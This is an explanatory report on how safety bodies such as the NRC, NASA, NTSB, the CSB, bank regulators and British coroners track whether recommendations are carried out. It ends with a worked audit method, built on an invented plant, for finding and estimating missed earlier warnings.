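A deadline like that can encourage people to close items too early, but the agency had also tightened its controls. According to Dyer and Paperiello, a senior official now had to certify that each item was complete. Officials at that level also reviewed every item the agency had already closed and verified that the work was complete. Where appropriate, staff would check whether a change had been effective, generally within a year.

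The NRC's *Status of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2008) explains how staff applied these controls, though the quality of the evidence varies widely. One recommendation called for stronger guidance for inspectors on checking that plants learn from events elsewhere. The NRC revised the procedure in 2003, and reviewers later read 30 inspection reports, 15 each from 2004 and 2005. They confirmed that inspectors had received the revision and were using it, that the guidance was stronger, and that it had caused no unintended problems. These checks went well beyond confirming that the procedure had been rewritten, but they provided little evidence about whether plants were learning more from each other's experience.

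Another recommendation concerned the plants' programmes for controlling boric acid corrosion. NRC staff audited five plants, and inspectors then examined the programmes at all operating plants. They judged the programmes generally adequate and rated every problem they found as having very low safety significance. This is stronger evidence because the inspectors looked at what plants were doing to control the corrosion.

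Some recommendations were worded so that staff could close them before most of the work was done. Under one, the NRC was to collect information about cracking and corrosion, then propose a course of action and a schedule. Staff did this, closed the recommendation, and moved the proposed actions to a separate plan. That was legitimate, but an auditor who counted only completed recommendations would not know whether anyone had carried out the plan.

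Staff could also close an item by deciding not to change anything. Plants send summaries of their inspections and repairs to the NRC after refuelling. The first task force had found that the agency rarely reviewed these reports, and thought that reading Davis-Besse's 2000 report might have given the NRC another chance to discover the damage. In response, the NRC decided that plants should keep sending the reports and that its regional offices and researchers would use them, but that the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation would not routinely review them. Staff recorded their reasons, so this counts as follow-up, but they also decided that nobody needed to check later whether the arrangement worked.

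By contrast, a high-priority recommendation on stricter nozzle inspections was still open in February 2008, more than five years after the task force's report. It depended partly on changes to an engineering society's code. But there had been a good deal of progress, because the NRC had required specific inspections by binding order since February 2003 instead of waiting for the code to change.

The first task force had also wanted the NRC to check what plants did after receiving its warnings. The NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations* include short-term and long-term verification of plants' responses to significant notices. The agency began with an older notice about cooling-water problems and planned to examine three plants in each of its four regions. In a later summary, the NRC reported that a sample of notices unrelated to Davis-Besse had been generally effective.

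### A permanent programme

The second task force had called for a corrective action programme covering the whole agency. NRC staff put a proposal to the commissioners on 8 December 2004, and the commissioners endorsed it a week later. In a progress report, the NRC promised that the programme would be ready by the end of 2005. The executive director approved it on 1 August 2006, seven months late.

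The NRC directive reserves the programme for serious problems. Recommendations from accident investigations, internal task forces, the agency's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, are all candidates. A problem has to have significant implications and a root cause that someone can identify, and the NRC must be able to act on it. Finally, leaving it without a lasting fix would have to threaten the agency's strategic goals, or fixing it would have to make NRC staff substantially safer. The directive then lays down these steps:

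1. A board of senior managers decides whether the problem qualifies, and the executive director gives it to one office.
2. That office analyses the root cause and writes a plan, which must explain how the NRC will prevent anyone from later removing the change without proper review.
3. The board approves the plan. Any member from the office concerned stands aside.
4. The office does the work and submits documents to prove it. The board decides whether to close the item.
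5. The programme manager opens a new entry in the tracking system for an effectiveness review.

The effectiveness review has its own entry, so it stays on the list after the original item has closed. Plisco said the review might be due six months or two years later. Reviewers have to find out whether the problem has come back, whether the change is still in place and likely to remain so, and whether the change has created a new problem.

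A check at closure could not catch the later removal of a change, and the requirement to protect changes addresses that failure. Plisco's team wrote its reasons into the directive so that anyone who wanted to change the programme years later would know what it was for.

One weakness is that the office that made the change also reviews its effectiveness, although the programme manager independently assesses the result. Another is that the high threshold leaves most recommendations to the agency's ordinary tracking. When Plisco's team tried the criteria on a report about the 2005 hurricane season, only three items qualified. The threshold saves effort for the problems that matter most, but it is hard to know in advance which those are. James Dyer, one of the two office directors, told the commissioners in 2004 that some medium- and low-priority Davis-Besse items might bring the more profound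 changes in the long run, because they improved training and the agency's basic systems.

### Six older cases

While designing the programme, the team also asked NRC offices to review what they had done after six events between 1990 and 2000. This was separate from the 2004 review. The events included a loss of electrical power at one nuclear plant, a failed steam generator tube at another, an intruder's forced entry to Three Mile Island and the loss of a radioactive source at a cancer centre.

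The reviewers first had to work out what the agency's major events had been, because nobody had kept a list. Documents from before 1999, when the NRC did not yet have its electronic archive, were especially hard to find. Staff sometimes had to interview people who had worked on the original changes. Plisco recognized that these people knew the history but were not the right ones to judge whether their own work had succeeded.

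At the NRC briefing, he reported no outstanding safety issues and no significant deficiencies in the corrective actions. There were some loose ends, however:

- Staff lost communications during the 2005 hurricanes, a problem that the NRC had already identified after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.
- After the steam generator failure at Indian Point in 2000, a review had found weaknesses in the plant's programme for checking its tubes. The NRC could not confirm that any inspector had gone back to see whether the plant had corrected them.
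- The same review had called for a way to get independent technical advice from the agency's research office. Staff had started on this but not finished, and nobody had entered it in a tracking system.

This result is better than the 2004 review's, which is consistent with how the NRC chose the cases. The team wanted a cross-section of events and offices, whereas the 2004 review covered problems that already seemed to have come back. But six cases are too few to show how well the agency generally followed up its lessons.

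Security requirements had changed so much since the 1993 intrusion at Three Mile Island that it no longer made sense to test the original remedy on its own. Newer methods of assessing risk had also made some of the old recommendations seem less important and others more so. The reviewers had examined every recommendation in the six reports, including minor improvements, and they advised the NRC to concentrate on the serious ones in future.

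The programme was still running in 2008, and by then the NRC had reviewed two more old cases and the board had found nothing further to do (NRC, 2008). The board proposed adding a method for effectiveness reviews, making status reports quarterly instead of monthly, and allowing the executive director to hand management of the programme to another office. The last two changes may have sensibly saved effort on a programme with few items in it, but less frequent reporting and a lower position in the agency can also make a programme easier to neglect. Two years was too short to tell whether the NRC would maintain it.

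### NASA and the lessons of Challenger

The NRC had also built an online course around NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia to teach its inspectors to keep a questioning attitude. Its regional offices documented that all the managers and inspectors who had to take the course did so, but those records don't show whether their attitudes changed.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA had made a similar mistake before it lost Challenger and another crew of seven in January 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but NASA kept flying the shuttles until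 a seal failed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents at length. It examined both how foam had damaged Columbia's wing and how NASA had responded to the presidential commission on Challenger. That commission had called for a safety organisation with real authority, independent of the shuttle programme. NASA never fully carried out this recommendation. It created a safety office at its headquarters, but the programme's own safety staff still depended on the programme for money.

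Other improvements had faded. The Board concluded that several old habits had returned by the time of the Columbia accident: pressure to keep to the schedule, a safety staff that did not speak up, and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly. The NRC's reviewers had found much the same pattern, with changes that worked at first and then lapsed. But a change in habits is much harder to date than the removal of a rule. The NRC could look for a missing procedure or an unfinished task, while the Board had to judge how people behaved from emails, meeting records and interviews.

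The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to complete 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. At NASA's request, an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, judged whether NASA had met the intent of each of those 15. Deciding whether the shuttle was safe to launch remained NASA's responsibility.

About a month before the next flight, the group announced that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The three it had not fully met all concerned the danger that had destroyed Columbia: stopping the tank from shedding debris, making the shuttle better able to withstand impacts, and developing ways to inspect and repair damage in orbit.

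NASA went ahead and launched Discovery on 26 July 2005. A piece of foam weighing about a pound came off the tank but missed the shuttle. NASA had removed the section of foam that struck Columbia, but this piece came from a different section, which engineers had considered removing and left in place. The agency had dealt with the specific source of the Columbia accident better than with the general problem of falling foam. It did not launch another shuttle for almost a year.

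*Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reported wider complaints from seven members of the group. In an annex to the group's final report in August, they blamed poor leadership for continuing "cultural" problems and a loss of engineering rigour. The annex expressed only their views, not the whole group's, but it concerned the kind of change that the Board had found hardest to sustain. The NRC could require a review before anyone removed a procedure, but no such review would be triggered if people simply stopped asking awkward questions.

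## Who checks follow-up, and what can they compel?

NASA could launch Discovery with three recommendations unmet because the outside panel that judged its progress had no power to stop the flight. Most bodies that check follow-up have similarly limited powers. They can demand records and publish their findings, but someone else decides whether to change anything.

The table compares three American arrangements with the British one.

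| | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | Bank regulators' inspectors general | British coroners and public inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A transport accident | A chemical release that kills, seriously injures or does substantial damage | A bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount | A violent, unnatural or unexplained death; for an inquiry, usually a minister's decision |
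| Who checks follow-up | Its own staff and board members | Its own staff and board members | The inspector general of the failed bank's federal regulator | Nobody in particular, once the coroner or inquiry has finished |
| Records they can demand | Records related to the accident | Evidence related to the accident | The regulator's own files | Documents and testimony, but only while the case is open |
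| Must anyone act? | No, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days | No, but two federal departments or agencies must reply within 180 days | No, though the regulator normally answers the report | No, but anyone who receives a coroner's report must reply within 56 days |
| What the public sees | Recommendations, replies and current status | Recommendations and current status | The review | Reports, and many of the replies to coroners |

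### The NTSB and the duty to reply

The NTSB's guide for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, explains that the agency "can only make recommendations" and argue for them. Its legal powers are strongest during the investigation, when the U.S. Code lets its staff enter the accident site and inspect what they find there. After it issues recommendations, the NTSB depends mainly on what the recipients tell it.

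The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it, with a timetable for anything it adopts and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. The NTSB also asks airlines, manufacturers and other recipients to reply within 90 days, but this law does not require them to.

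A duty to give reasons would have helped the controllers, who were not told why their proposals about Route 4 weren't adopted. If the NTSB had made the same proposals to the Secretary, the department would have had to explain any refusal publicly.

In 2024 Congress repealed a requirement for yearly reports on the regulatory status of recommendations, one of its own checks on follow-up. The Secretary must still report each year on recommendations about airlines and explain every missed deadline.

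The department has since tightened its internal procedure. An order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which took effect on 28 July and replaced rules from 1994, requires each of its agencies to meet the NTSB at least once a quarter. Every year the agencies must also give the department's policy office a written account of each open recommendation and what they intend to do next. An agency must tell that office if it and the NTSB are deadlocked, for example over cost. The day before the order came, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the safety gaps behind the Reagan National collision remained.

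Some of the order's wording could make follow-up harder to audit. The law requires the Secretary to state a refusal, but the order tells agencies to "identify barriers" to adoption. A letter that lists barriers may leave it unclear whether the agency has refused or is still trying. The order also aims to "close out" open recommendations, but the NTSB can close a recommendation that nobody has carried out.

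### What "closed" means

NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the codes that the agency uses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | The NTSB has had no reply yet |
| Open, response received | A reply has arrived, but the board members have not approved the staff's assessment |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans to do something else that would serve the same purpose |
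| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, proposes an inadequate alternative or is too slow, and the NTSB still wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient reports that it has done what the NTSB asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient reports that it has done something else that serves the same purpose |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient reports that it has done more than the NTSB envisaged |
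| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further, or time has run out; a separate code covers recipients that never replied |
| Closed, reconsidered | The NTSB accepts the recipient's reasons for refusing, or finds that the recipient had already complied or could not do what it asked |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have removed the need, for example because the company has gone out of business |
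| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced this one |

An auditor needs the full status code of an NTSB recommendation, because "closed" alone can mean that the recipient complied, that it refused and the NTSB gave up, or that the recommendation was a mistake. "Open, acceptable" means only that the recipient has promised to act.

Even when the NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable, it starts from the recipient's own account. NTSB staff assess the reply and any documents that come with it, but the definitions do not require them to inspect the work or check later whether it was effective. In April 2026, for example, the NTSB closed three recommendations from the 2022 crash of a de Havilland Otter seaplane in Washington State, which killed ten people. A missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail control to unscrew in flight. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that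 the manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair the mechanism or take it apart. The manufacturer also warned operators about unapproved seals that made correct assembly harder. The revised manual shows that the manufacturer did what the NTSB asked, but someone would have to visit the workshops to find out whether mechanics are fitting new rings.

### The NTSB's completion rate

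By late 2025 the NTSB had issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. On 30 September 2025, 1,143 were still open, including 454 about highways, 300 about aviation and 250 about railways.

The remaining 18 per cent is about 2,820 recommendations. If the two figures count recommendations the same way, subtracting the 1,143 open ones leaves roughly 1,680, or 11 per cent of the total, that the NTSB closed without acceptable action. Recipients refused some of these. The NTSB reconsidered or replaced others, and some no longer applied.

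A rate that covers nearly 60 years is a poor guide to recent performance. An aviation news item, AIN's *NTSB* (2007), also gave it as 82 per cent, at a time when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations and 989 were open. Even if every recipient ignored all 131 recommendations that the agency issued in 2025, the rate would fall by less than one percentage point:

131 ÷ 15,682 ≈ 0.8 per cent

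Figures for a single year are more informative, but they can also mislead. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 113 acceptable closures that year and 12 unacceptable ones. The acceptable share, 90 per cent, was higher than the long-run rate, but 2025 was a slow year, since recipients completed an average of 188 recommendations a year between 2021 and 2025. The FAA did worse than most recipients, with nine acceptable closures and six unacceptable.

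The annual rate also leaves out unresolved disputes. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department, its agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had 62 of these and the FAA had 60. Together, the department, its agencies and the Coast Guard completed only 36 recommendations to the NTSB's satisfaction that year.

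The NTSB's website gives different totals for 2025, with 67 acceptable closures, three urgent ones and nine unacceptable. The difference may come from recommendations with several recipients, which the agency can count once or many times. The annual report gives two totals for recommendations issued, 131 and 302. Anyone comparing completion rates between years or agencies would first need to know how the recommendations were counted.

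### The Chemical Safety Board and its own auditors

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the Texas City explosion, can likewise compel evidence during an investigation but cannot order anyone to carry out its recommendations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor must by law reply to its recommendations. The CSB rates a recommendation as "open, unacceptable" if the recipient has not replied within 270 days. Anyone can download the status of every recommendation from the CSB's *Recommendation Statuses*.

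Between 2000 and 2008, the Government Accountability Office and three inspectors general made 34 recommendations to the CSB itself about how it was run. The EPA's inspector general, who by then oversaw the CSB, later checked on all of them. The auditors interviewed board members and office directors, read the policies the CSB had written in response, and tested a selection of its data on chemical incidents.

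They published the results in EPA Office of Inspector General's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Did Not Take Effective Corrective Actions* (2011). Seven of the 34 recommendations were unfinished. The CSB had acted on the other 27, but the auditors decided that 13 of those needed more work. The two ways of counting give very different results:

- Closed: 27 ÷ 34 ≈ 79 per cent
- Closed and needing no more work: 14 ÷ 34 ≈ 41 per cent

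The second figure is partly a matter of opinion, because the auditors sometimes wrote only that the CSB "could benefit from improvements". The recommendations were about management, so the audit did not measure whether chemical plants had become safer. It does show how far a closure rate can fall when someone checks the closed items.

In July 2000 the Government Accountability Office asked the CSB for clear policies on conflicts of interest, partly to keep investigations impartial. The CSB took more than eight years to finish them. In 2002 another watchdog asked for a written strategy for improving the agency's management controls. Staff drafted one that May but never completed it. The 2011 auditors thought completing it could have prevented many of the later delays.

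Over the same period, the CSB had introduced better software for tracking its recommendations to others. An organisation that follows up well with others can evidently still be poor at checking its own actions.

The audit took 18 months and cost about $1.02 million, nearly a tenth of the CSB's 2010 budget and roughly $30,000 per recommendation. Some of the money went on wider questions about the agency's management, but the cost helps explain why routine tracking often goes no further than checking paperwork. The CSB agreed to all the auditors' new recommendations and set dates for them, leaving a later auditor to check whether it followed through.

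The CSB is also vulnerable because it is small and depends on Congress for its money. In 2025 the White House proposed ending its funding from fiscal year 2026. If such an agency closes, no one will be responsible for following up its open recommendations unless another body takes over the work.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike the NTSB and the CSB, bank regulators can order a correction and penalise a bank that does not make it. A review after a bank failure therefore has to examine whether the regulator used these powers soon enough.

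Federal law requires such a review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, normally $50 million. The inspector general of the bank's federal regulator then has six months to explain why the bank's problems led to the loss, review how the regulator supervised the bank and recommend improvements.

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. After it announced a $1.8 billion loss, depositors tried to withdraw more than $42 billion in a day, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's figure reproduced by the research blog beSpacific. That is more than 300 times the usual threshold.

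When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, triple the average among its peers, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Each finding is a written instruction to fix a weakness, so supervisors had identified the problems and told the bank about them, but the bank had not resolved them.

The number alone does not prove that supervisors were too lenient. A fast-growing bank may attract more examinations and so more findings, and 31 minor findings could matter less than one serious one. The reviewers also had to check whether supervisors escalated problems that persisted, either by taking them to more senior people or by using a stronger measure.

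Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the first review. It put most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, but concluded that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve 2023, covering letter). Barr's team called for faster and more forceful supervision, and a later Federal Reserve speech described the steps the Fed was taking to encourage timely escalation.

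The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*, published in September 2023, found that supervisors had not adapted their approach as the bank's risks changed. ABA Banking Journal reported that examiners had identified various weaknesses but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, seven months before it failed. The inspector general concluded that supervisors should have acted sooner or more strongly on several occasions, but acknowledged that this was clear "with the benefit of hindsight".

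The Federal Reserve's head of supervision replied that these findings reinforced Barr's, but the law firm Davis Polk, which advises banks, noted that the two reviews differed in an important way on the causes. Barr had partly blamed lighter regulation and a less assertive culture among supervisors. The inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff, did not blame the change in culture, and blamed lighter regulation only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Both reviews found weak escalation, but their explanations imply different remedies. The Federal Reserve needs to change the rules if they held supervisors back, but stricter rules may make little difference if supervisors already had the power to act and did not use it.

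The Federal Reserve published more than two dozen supervisory documents that it would normally keep confidential, so outsiders can judge this disagreement better than most others. It also warned that Barr's team had worked only from 13 March to 28 April, and that a longer study might reach different conclusions (Federal Reserve 2023, preface).

The Federal Reserve has since begun a new review at the urging of Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor. The *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's review as hurried and limited in scope. But the division responsible for supervision started the new review, whose independence will therefore depend on who does the work and who controls the conclusions.

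### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In Britain, a coroner or a public inquiry can compel people to give evidence, but neither has any power over what happens to its recommendations. An inquiry shuts down after it reports. A coroner can require a reply, but cannot reopen the matter if the reply is poor or the recipient breaks a promise.

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, killed six people. It spread over the outside of the building, and some of the dead had followed advice to stay in their flats. After the inquests in 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the government department responsible for building regulations. She recommended that it review its official fire safety guidance, particularly on fire spreading over external walls, so that its users could understand it. She also wanted clearer national advice on when residents should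 stay or leave, and wanted the department to encourage landlords to consider fitting sprinklers in existing high-rise blocks.

The minister, Eric Pickles, replied in May 2013 that the department would review the guidance and publish a new edition in 2016/17. The department had not done so by 14 June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London spread over the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people.

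In NTSB terms, the minister's reply might have counted as "open, acceptable response", since it promised an action and gave a date. Somebody reviewing it each year could have downgraded it as the work fell behind schedule. A cross-party group of MPs interested in fire safety kept pressing ministers but could not require them to act. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in its final report in September 2024 that the department had not treated the coroner's recommendation about the guidance with any urgency.

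Whoever tracked the promise would also have had to question the promised date. Contractors put up Grenfell's cladding during a refurbishment that ended in 2016, so the department could have kept its promise and still been too late for this building. Clearer guidance in 2013 or 2014 might have changed the choice of cladding, though other failures also contributed, including misleading claims by manufacturers and poor checks by those responsible for the refurbishment.

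### Proposals to track British recommendations

In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries since 1990.

The Grenfell inquiry wanted the law to require a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and select committees. The government would have to describe what it had done about each recommendation, or explain why it had rejected it, and report to Parliament every year. In the same month, a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent committee of both Houses to monitor what became of inquiries' recommendations. The two proposals would work well together, because a record is of limited use unless someone reads it and questions ministers about it.

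In February 2025 the government agreed to publish a record of recommendations from public inquiries since 2024, and to consider making this a legal requirement as part of a wider review of inquiries. This commitment was narrower than the Grenfell proposal. A record confined to recent inquiries would omit the Lakanal House recommendations, which were older and came from a coroner. Without a legal duty, a later government could stop updating the record.

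### Does tracking work?

These arrangements provide little evidence that tracking makes organisations carry out more recommendations, and none that it reduces accidents. The NTSB's completion rate has no comparison group, and recipients might have made many of the same changes if nobody had kept a list. Progress on the Davis-Besse recommendations was rapid in 2004, but the NRC's chairman set a deadline at about the time the agency tightened its controls, so the deadline may explain the progress.

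A better test would compare similar recommendations with and without a particular kind of follow-up. The Transportation Department's new order may allow this. It requires the department's agencies to meet quarterly with the NTSB and report yearly on open recommendations, but it does not cover the Coast Guard, which belongs to another department. If the department's agencies began to complete recommendations faster while the Coast Guard's pace stayed the same, that would suggest the new procedure was helping. However, the Coast Guard receives few recommendations, so the comparison would need several years of data and would have to account for how difficult each recommendation was.

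It is hard to show that a recommendation reduced accidents, because serious accidents are rare and have many causes, and traffic, technology and regulation all change while the recommendation is being carried out. *Fiscal Year 2015 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (Tinney, 2015) describes a CSB survey of closed recommendations that was not designed to measure their impact. Tinney noted that the agency's incident database relied on media reports, which are incomplete and often inaccurate. Without a reliable count of accidents before and after a change, nobody can tell whether the change reduced them.

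A high acceptance rate also proves little because some recommendations are easy to satisfy. After a ship's anchor struck an oil pipeline off California, causing a spill in 2021, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt safety management systems. The regulator issued it in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation among its successes. The bulletin was voluntary, so every operator could have ignored it without affecting the NTSB's completion rate. If a safety board is judged by that rate, it has a reason to ask for bulletins and reviews instead of expensive changes that recipients are likely to refuse.

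## How does an auditor find all the earlier warnings?

A safety board's completion rate covers only its own recommendations. A follow-up auditor has to look further, because the warning that mattered may never have become a recommendation, or may be in a file that nobody has connected with the accident. The auditor has to list the warnings and estimate how many are missing before testing how people handled them.

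### Setting the limits

Suppose the owner of the invented chemical plant orders an audit after the September overflow. The auditor starts by writing down which hazard, period and organisations the search will cover. For the hazard, any failure that could let a tank overfill unnoticed is about the right scope. If she searched only for a sticking float on this tank, she would miss the same type of float sticking on the tank next door, but a search for anything wrong with the tanks would turn up thousands of reports about rust and dripping valves. The period could begin when the plant first fitted floats of this type, say five years earlier, and end when the tank overflowed. She should include the maintenance contractor, the float's manufacturer and the regulator, since any of them may hold records that the plant lacks.

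The auditor should set these limits before reading much. She already knows that the accident happened, so she would be tempted to extend the period by a month to include one damning email. She can still change the limits later if she records the date and her reason.

Regulators can set such limits in great detail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) to the carmaker Tesla about late crash reports. The letter defines "Tesla" to include any contractors, consultants and law firms involved in the reporting. "Document" covers drafts, calendars, recordings and backup tapes, and a copy with a comment added counts as a separate document. That last rule is useful to an auditor because a note in the margin may be the only evidence that anyone read a warning.

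### Searching the records

Preserving the records can't wait until the auditor has settled all this. If the tank overflows in September and the plant's control system overwrites its level readings after six months, the data from the March failure is about to disappear. Someone has to stop automatic deletion on the first day, copy the stored data and collect the paper diaries.

The search itself should cover several kinds of record, because each can reveal warnings that the others leave out.

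| Where to look | What it may hold at the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Event logs and stored instrument data | High levels with no alarm, including some that nobody noticed |
| Maintenance records | Repeated cleaning of the same float, or an unusual number of orders for spares |
| Complaints and hazard reports | A neighbour's complaint about a smell of solvent |
| Staff emails and messages | A question about whether "that float" is still playing up |
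| Audit and inspection findings | An insurer's comment that nobody tests the alarms with liquid |
| Other operators' events | A bulletin about the same type of float sticking at another company's plant |

A keyword search is quick but can easily miss the most relevant entries. At the invented plant, both technicians wrote "cleaned, working", so a search for "alarm" or "failure" would find neither entry. The auditor can test her search terms on warnings she already knows about and add terms that would have found any she missed, such as the tank's equipment number.

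Broader search terms bring in more irrelevant material. In 2025 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, was breaking traffic laws. NHTSA started with its own list of 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports from Tesla, and asked the company to search its records for more. Tesla replied that words describing traffic violations also brought up many unrelated items, and someone had to read each one. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), 8,313 records remained in January 2026 and Tesla could process about 300 a day, or nearly 28 days' work. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions about each relevant incident at a rate of only ten incidents a week.

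Interviews can lead the auditor to warnings that her search terms missed. She should talk to people who raised concerns, including contractors and former employees, and ask whom they told, when, and whether they wrote anything down. Ideally, she asks before showing them any documents, which could shape what they remember. She can then look for the email or diary entry that each person describes. The Reagan National investigation showed that some people will not speak freely while they still work for the organisation.

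### Merging duplicates and recording exclusions

One failure can leave a log entry, a service sheet and three emails. The auditor counts these as one warning but keeps all five documents, because they may show who the warning reached. She also has to avoid merging separate failures. For example, March and June entries in a defect log may have the same wording but describe two failures, and the repetition is important evidence.

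Matching records usually depends on details such as time, place and equipment. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matches crash reports to local news stories, even though Tesla has removed the narratives from the reports. The reports still give the city, the vehicle and the time of the crash in Coordinated Universal Time. Electrek converts this to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome agree with the news story. An auditor at the plant might also have to adjust times and dates if the control system ignores summer time and the night shift dates its diary entries by the day the shift began.

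The auditor records a reason for everything she leaves out, for example that it concerns another hazard or falls outside the period. She should not leave out a warning because it was vague or somebody dealt with it well. Those judgements come later, and she cannot make them fairly if she has already removed the awkward cases. A second person should independently sort some of the same documents. If the two often disagree, the definition of the hazard probably needs to be more precise.

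### Estimating how many are missing

A long list may still be incomplete. If the auditor has two independent sources, she can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events appear in neither.

At the invented plant, the auditor counts the level instrument and alarm failures on all tanks over five years. She leaves out emails and audit comments that do not describe such a failure, because the method works only for events that could have appeared in either source. The plant's paperwork contains 60 failures and the control system's stored data contains 45, with 30 in both, so her list has 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 failures.

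The stored data contains 30 of the 60 failures in the paperwork, or half. If the two sources are independent, the stored data should also contain about half of all the failures, including those missing from the paperwork. It contains 45 failures, so the total number should be about 90.

In general, let *a* be the number of events in one source, *b* the number in the other, *m* the number in both and *N* the unknown total. If the sources are independent, the second source should contain about the same share of the first source's events as of all events:

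*m* / *a* ≈ *b* / *N*

Rearranging gives the estimate:

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m* = 60 × 45 / 30 = 90

The list is therefore missing about 15 failures. Its completeness, the share of all relevant warnings that it contains, is 75 ÷ 90, or about 83 per cent. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks.

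The estimate is uncertain even when the sources are independent, because the overlap depends partly on chance. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 77 to 102 for the total, so between 2 and 27 failures could be missing. Poor matching can also distort the result. If the auditor misses five duplicates, she will find an overlap of 25 instead of 30. Her list will grow to 80 items because five failures appear on it twice. The estimated total will rise to 108, and the number apparently missing will almost double, from 15 to 28.

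### When both sources miss the same events

The assumption of independence is hard to meet, because the same features often make an event easy to find in more than one source. Suppose the control system saves a level reading only every ten minutes. An hour-long failure will probably appear in the stored data, and an operator is also likely to notice it and write it down. Both sources may miss a two-minute failure.

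The table shows how this could produce exactly the same counts at the plant, even though there were really 150 failures:

| | Long failures | Short failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| In the paperwork | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| In the stored data | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| In both | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| In neither | 3 | 72 | 75 |

The auditor again finds 60 failures in the paperwork, 45 in the stored data and 30 in both, and estimates a total of 90. That estimate implies that 15 failures are missing from both sources, but 75 are, nearly all of them short. The stored data contains half of the failures in the paperwork but only 30 per cent of all failures. The paperwork mostly covers long failures, which the control system records well, so the overlap makes the stored data look more complete than it is.

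If the auditor can tell long failures from short ones, she can estimate each group separately. The formula then gives 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 long failures and 20 × 10 / 2 = 100 short ones, which is correct. In practice, she could not put much trust in the second figure, because it depends on only two matches, and a third would reduce it to 67.

The estimate can also be too high. If operators don't write down failures that they know the control system has recorded, the overlap will be too small. But it is probably more common for sources to tend to catch the same events, which makes the estimate too low, so it is usually safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing sources that work differently, such as a defect log and an automatic recording rather than two diaries kept by the same shift.

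### Sampling the discarded documents

The auditor may also have collected a warning and failed to recognise it. Suppose she and her colleagues have set aside 20,000 documents as irrelevant. She picks 300 at random, has someone reread them carefully, and finds nothing relevant.

This doesn't prove that the other 19,700 are irrelevant. If a share *p* of the discarded documents is relevant, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is approximately:

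(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.01, the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. If more than 1 per cent of the documents were relevant, more than 95 per cent of samples of 300 would include at least one relevant document. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size, which here gives 3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent.

One per cent of 20,000 is 200 documents. This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero, but it is high for a list of 75 items. Even 200 missed documents could mean fewer than 200 missing warnings, because several could concern the same warning or warnings already on the list. To bring the limit down to 15 documents, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,600 with no relevant documents in it. If she finds even one relevant document among the 300, the limit rises to more than 300 documents. She should then work out why that document was overlooked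 and search for others like it.

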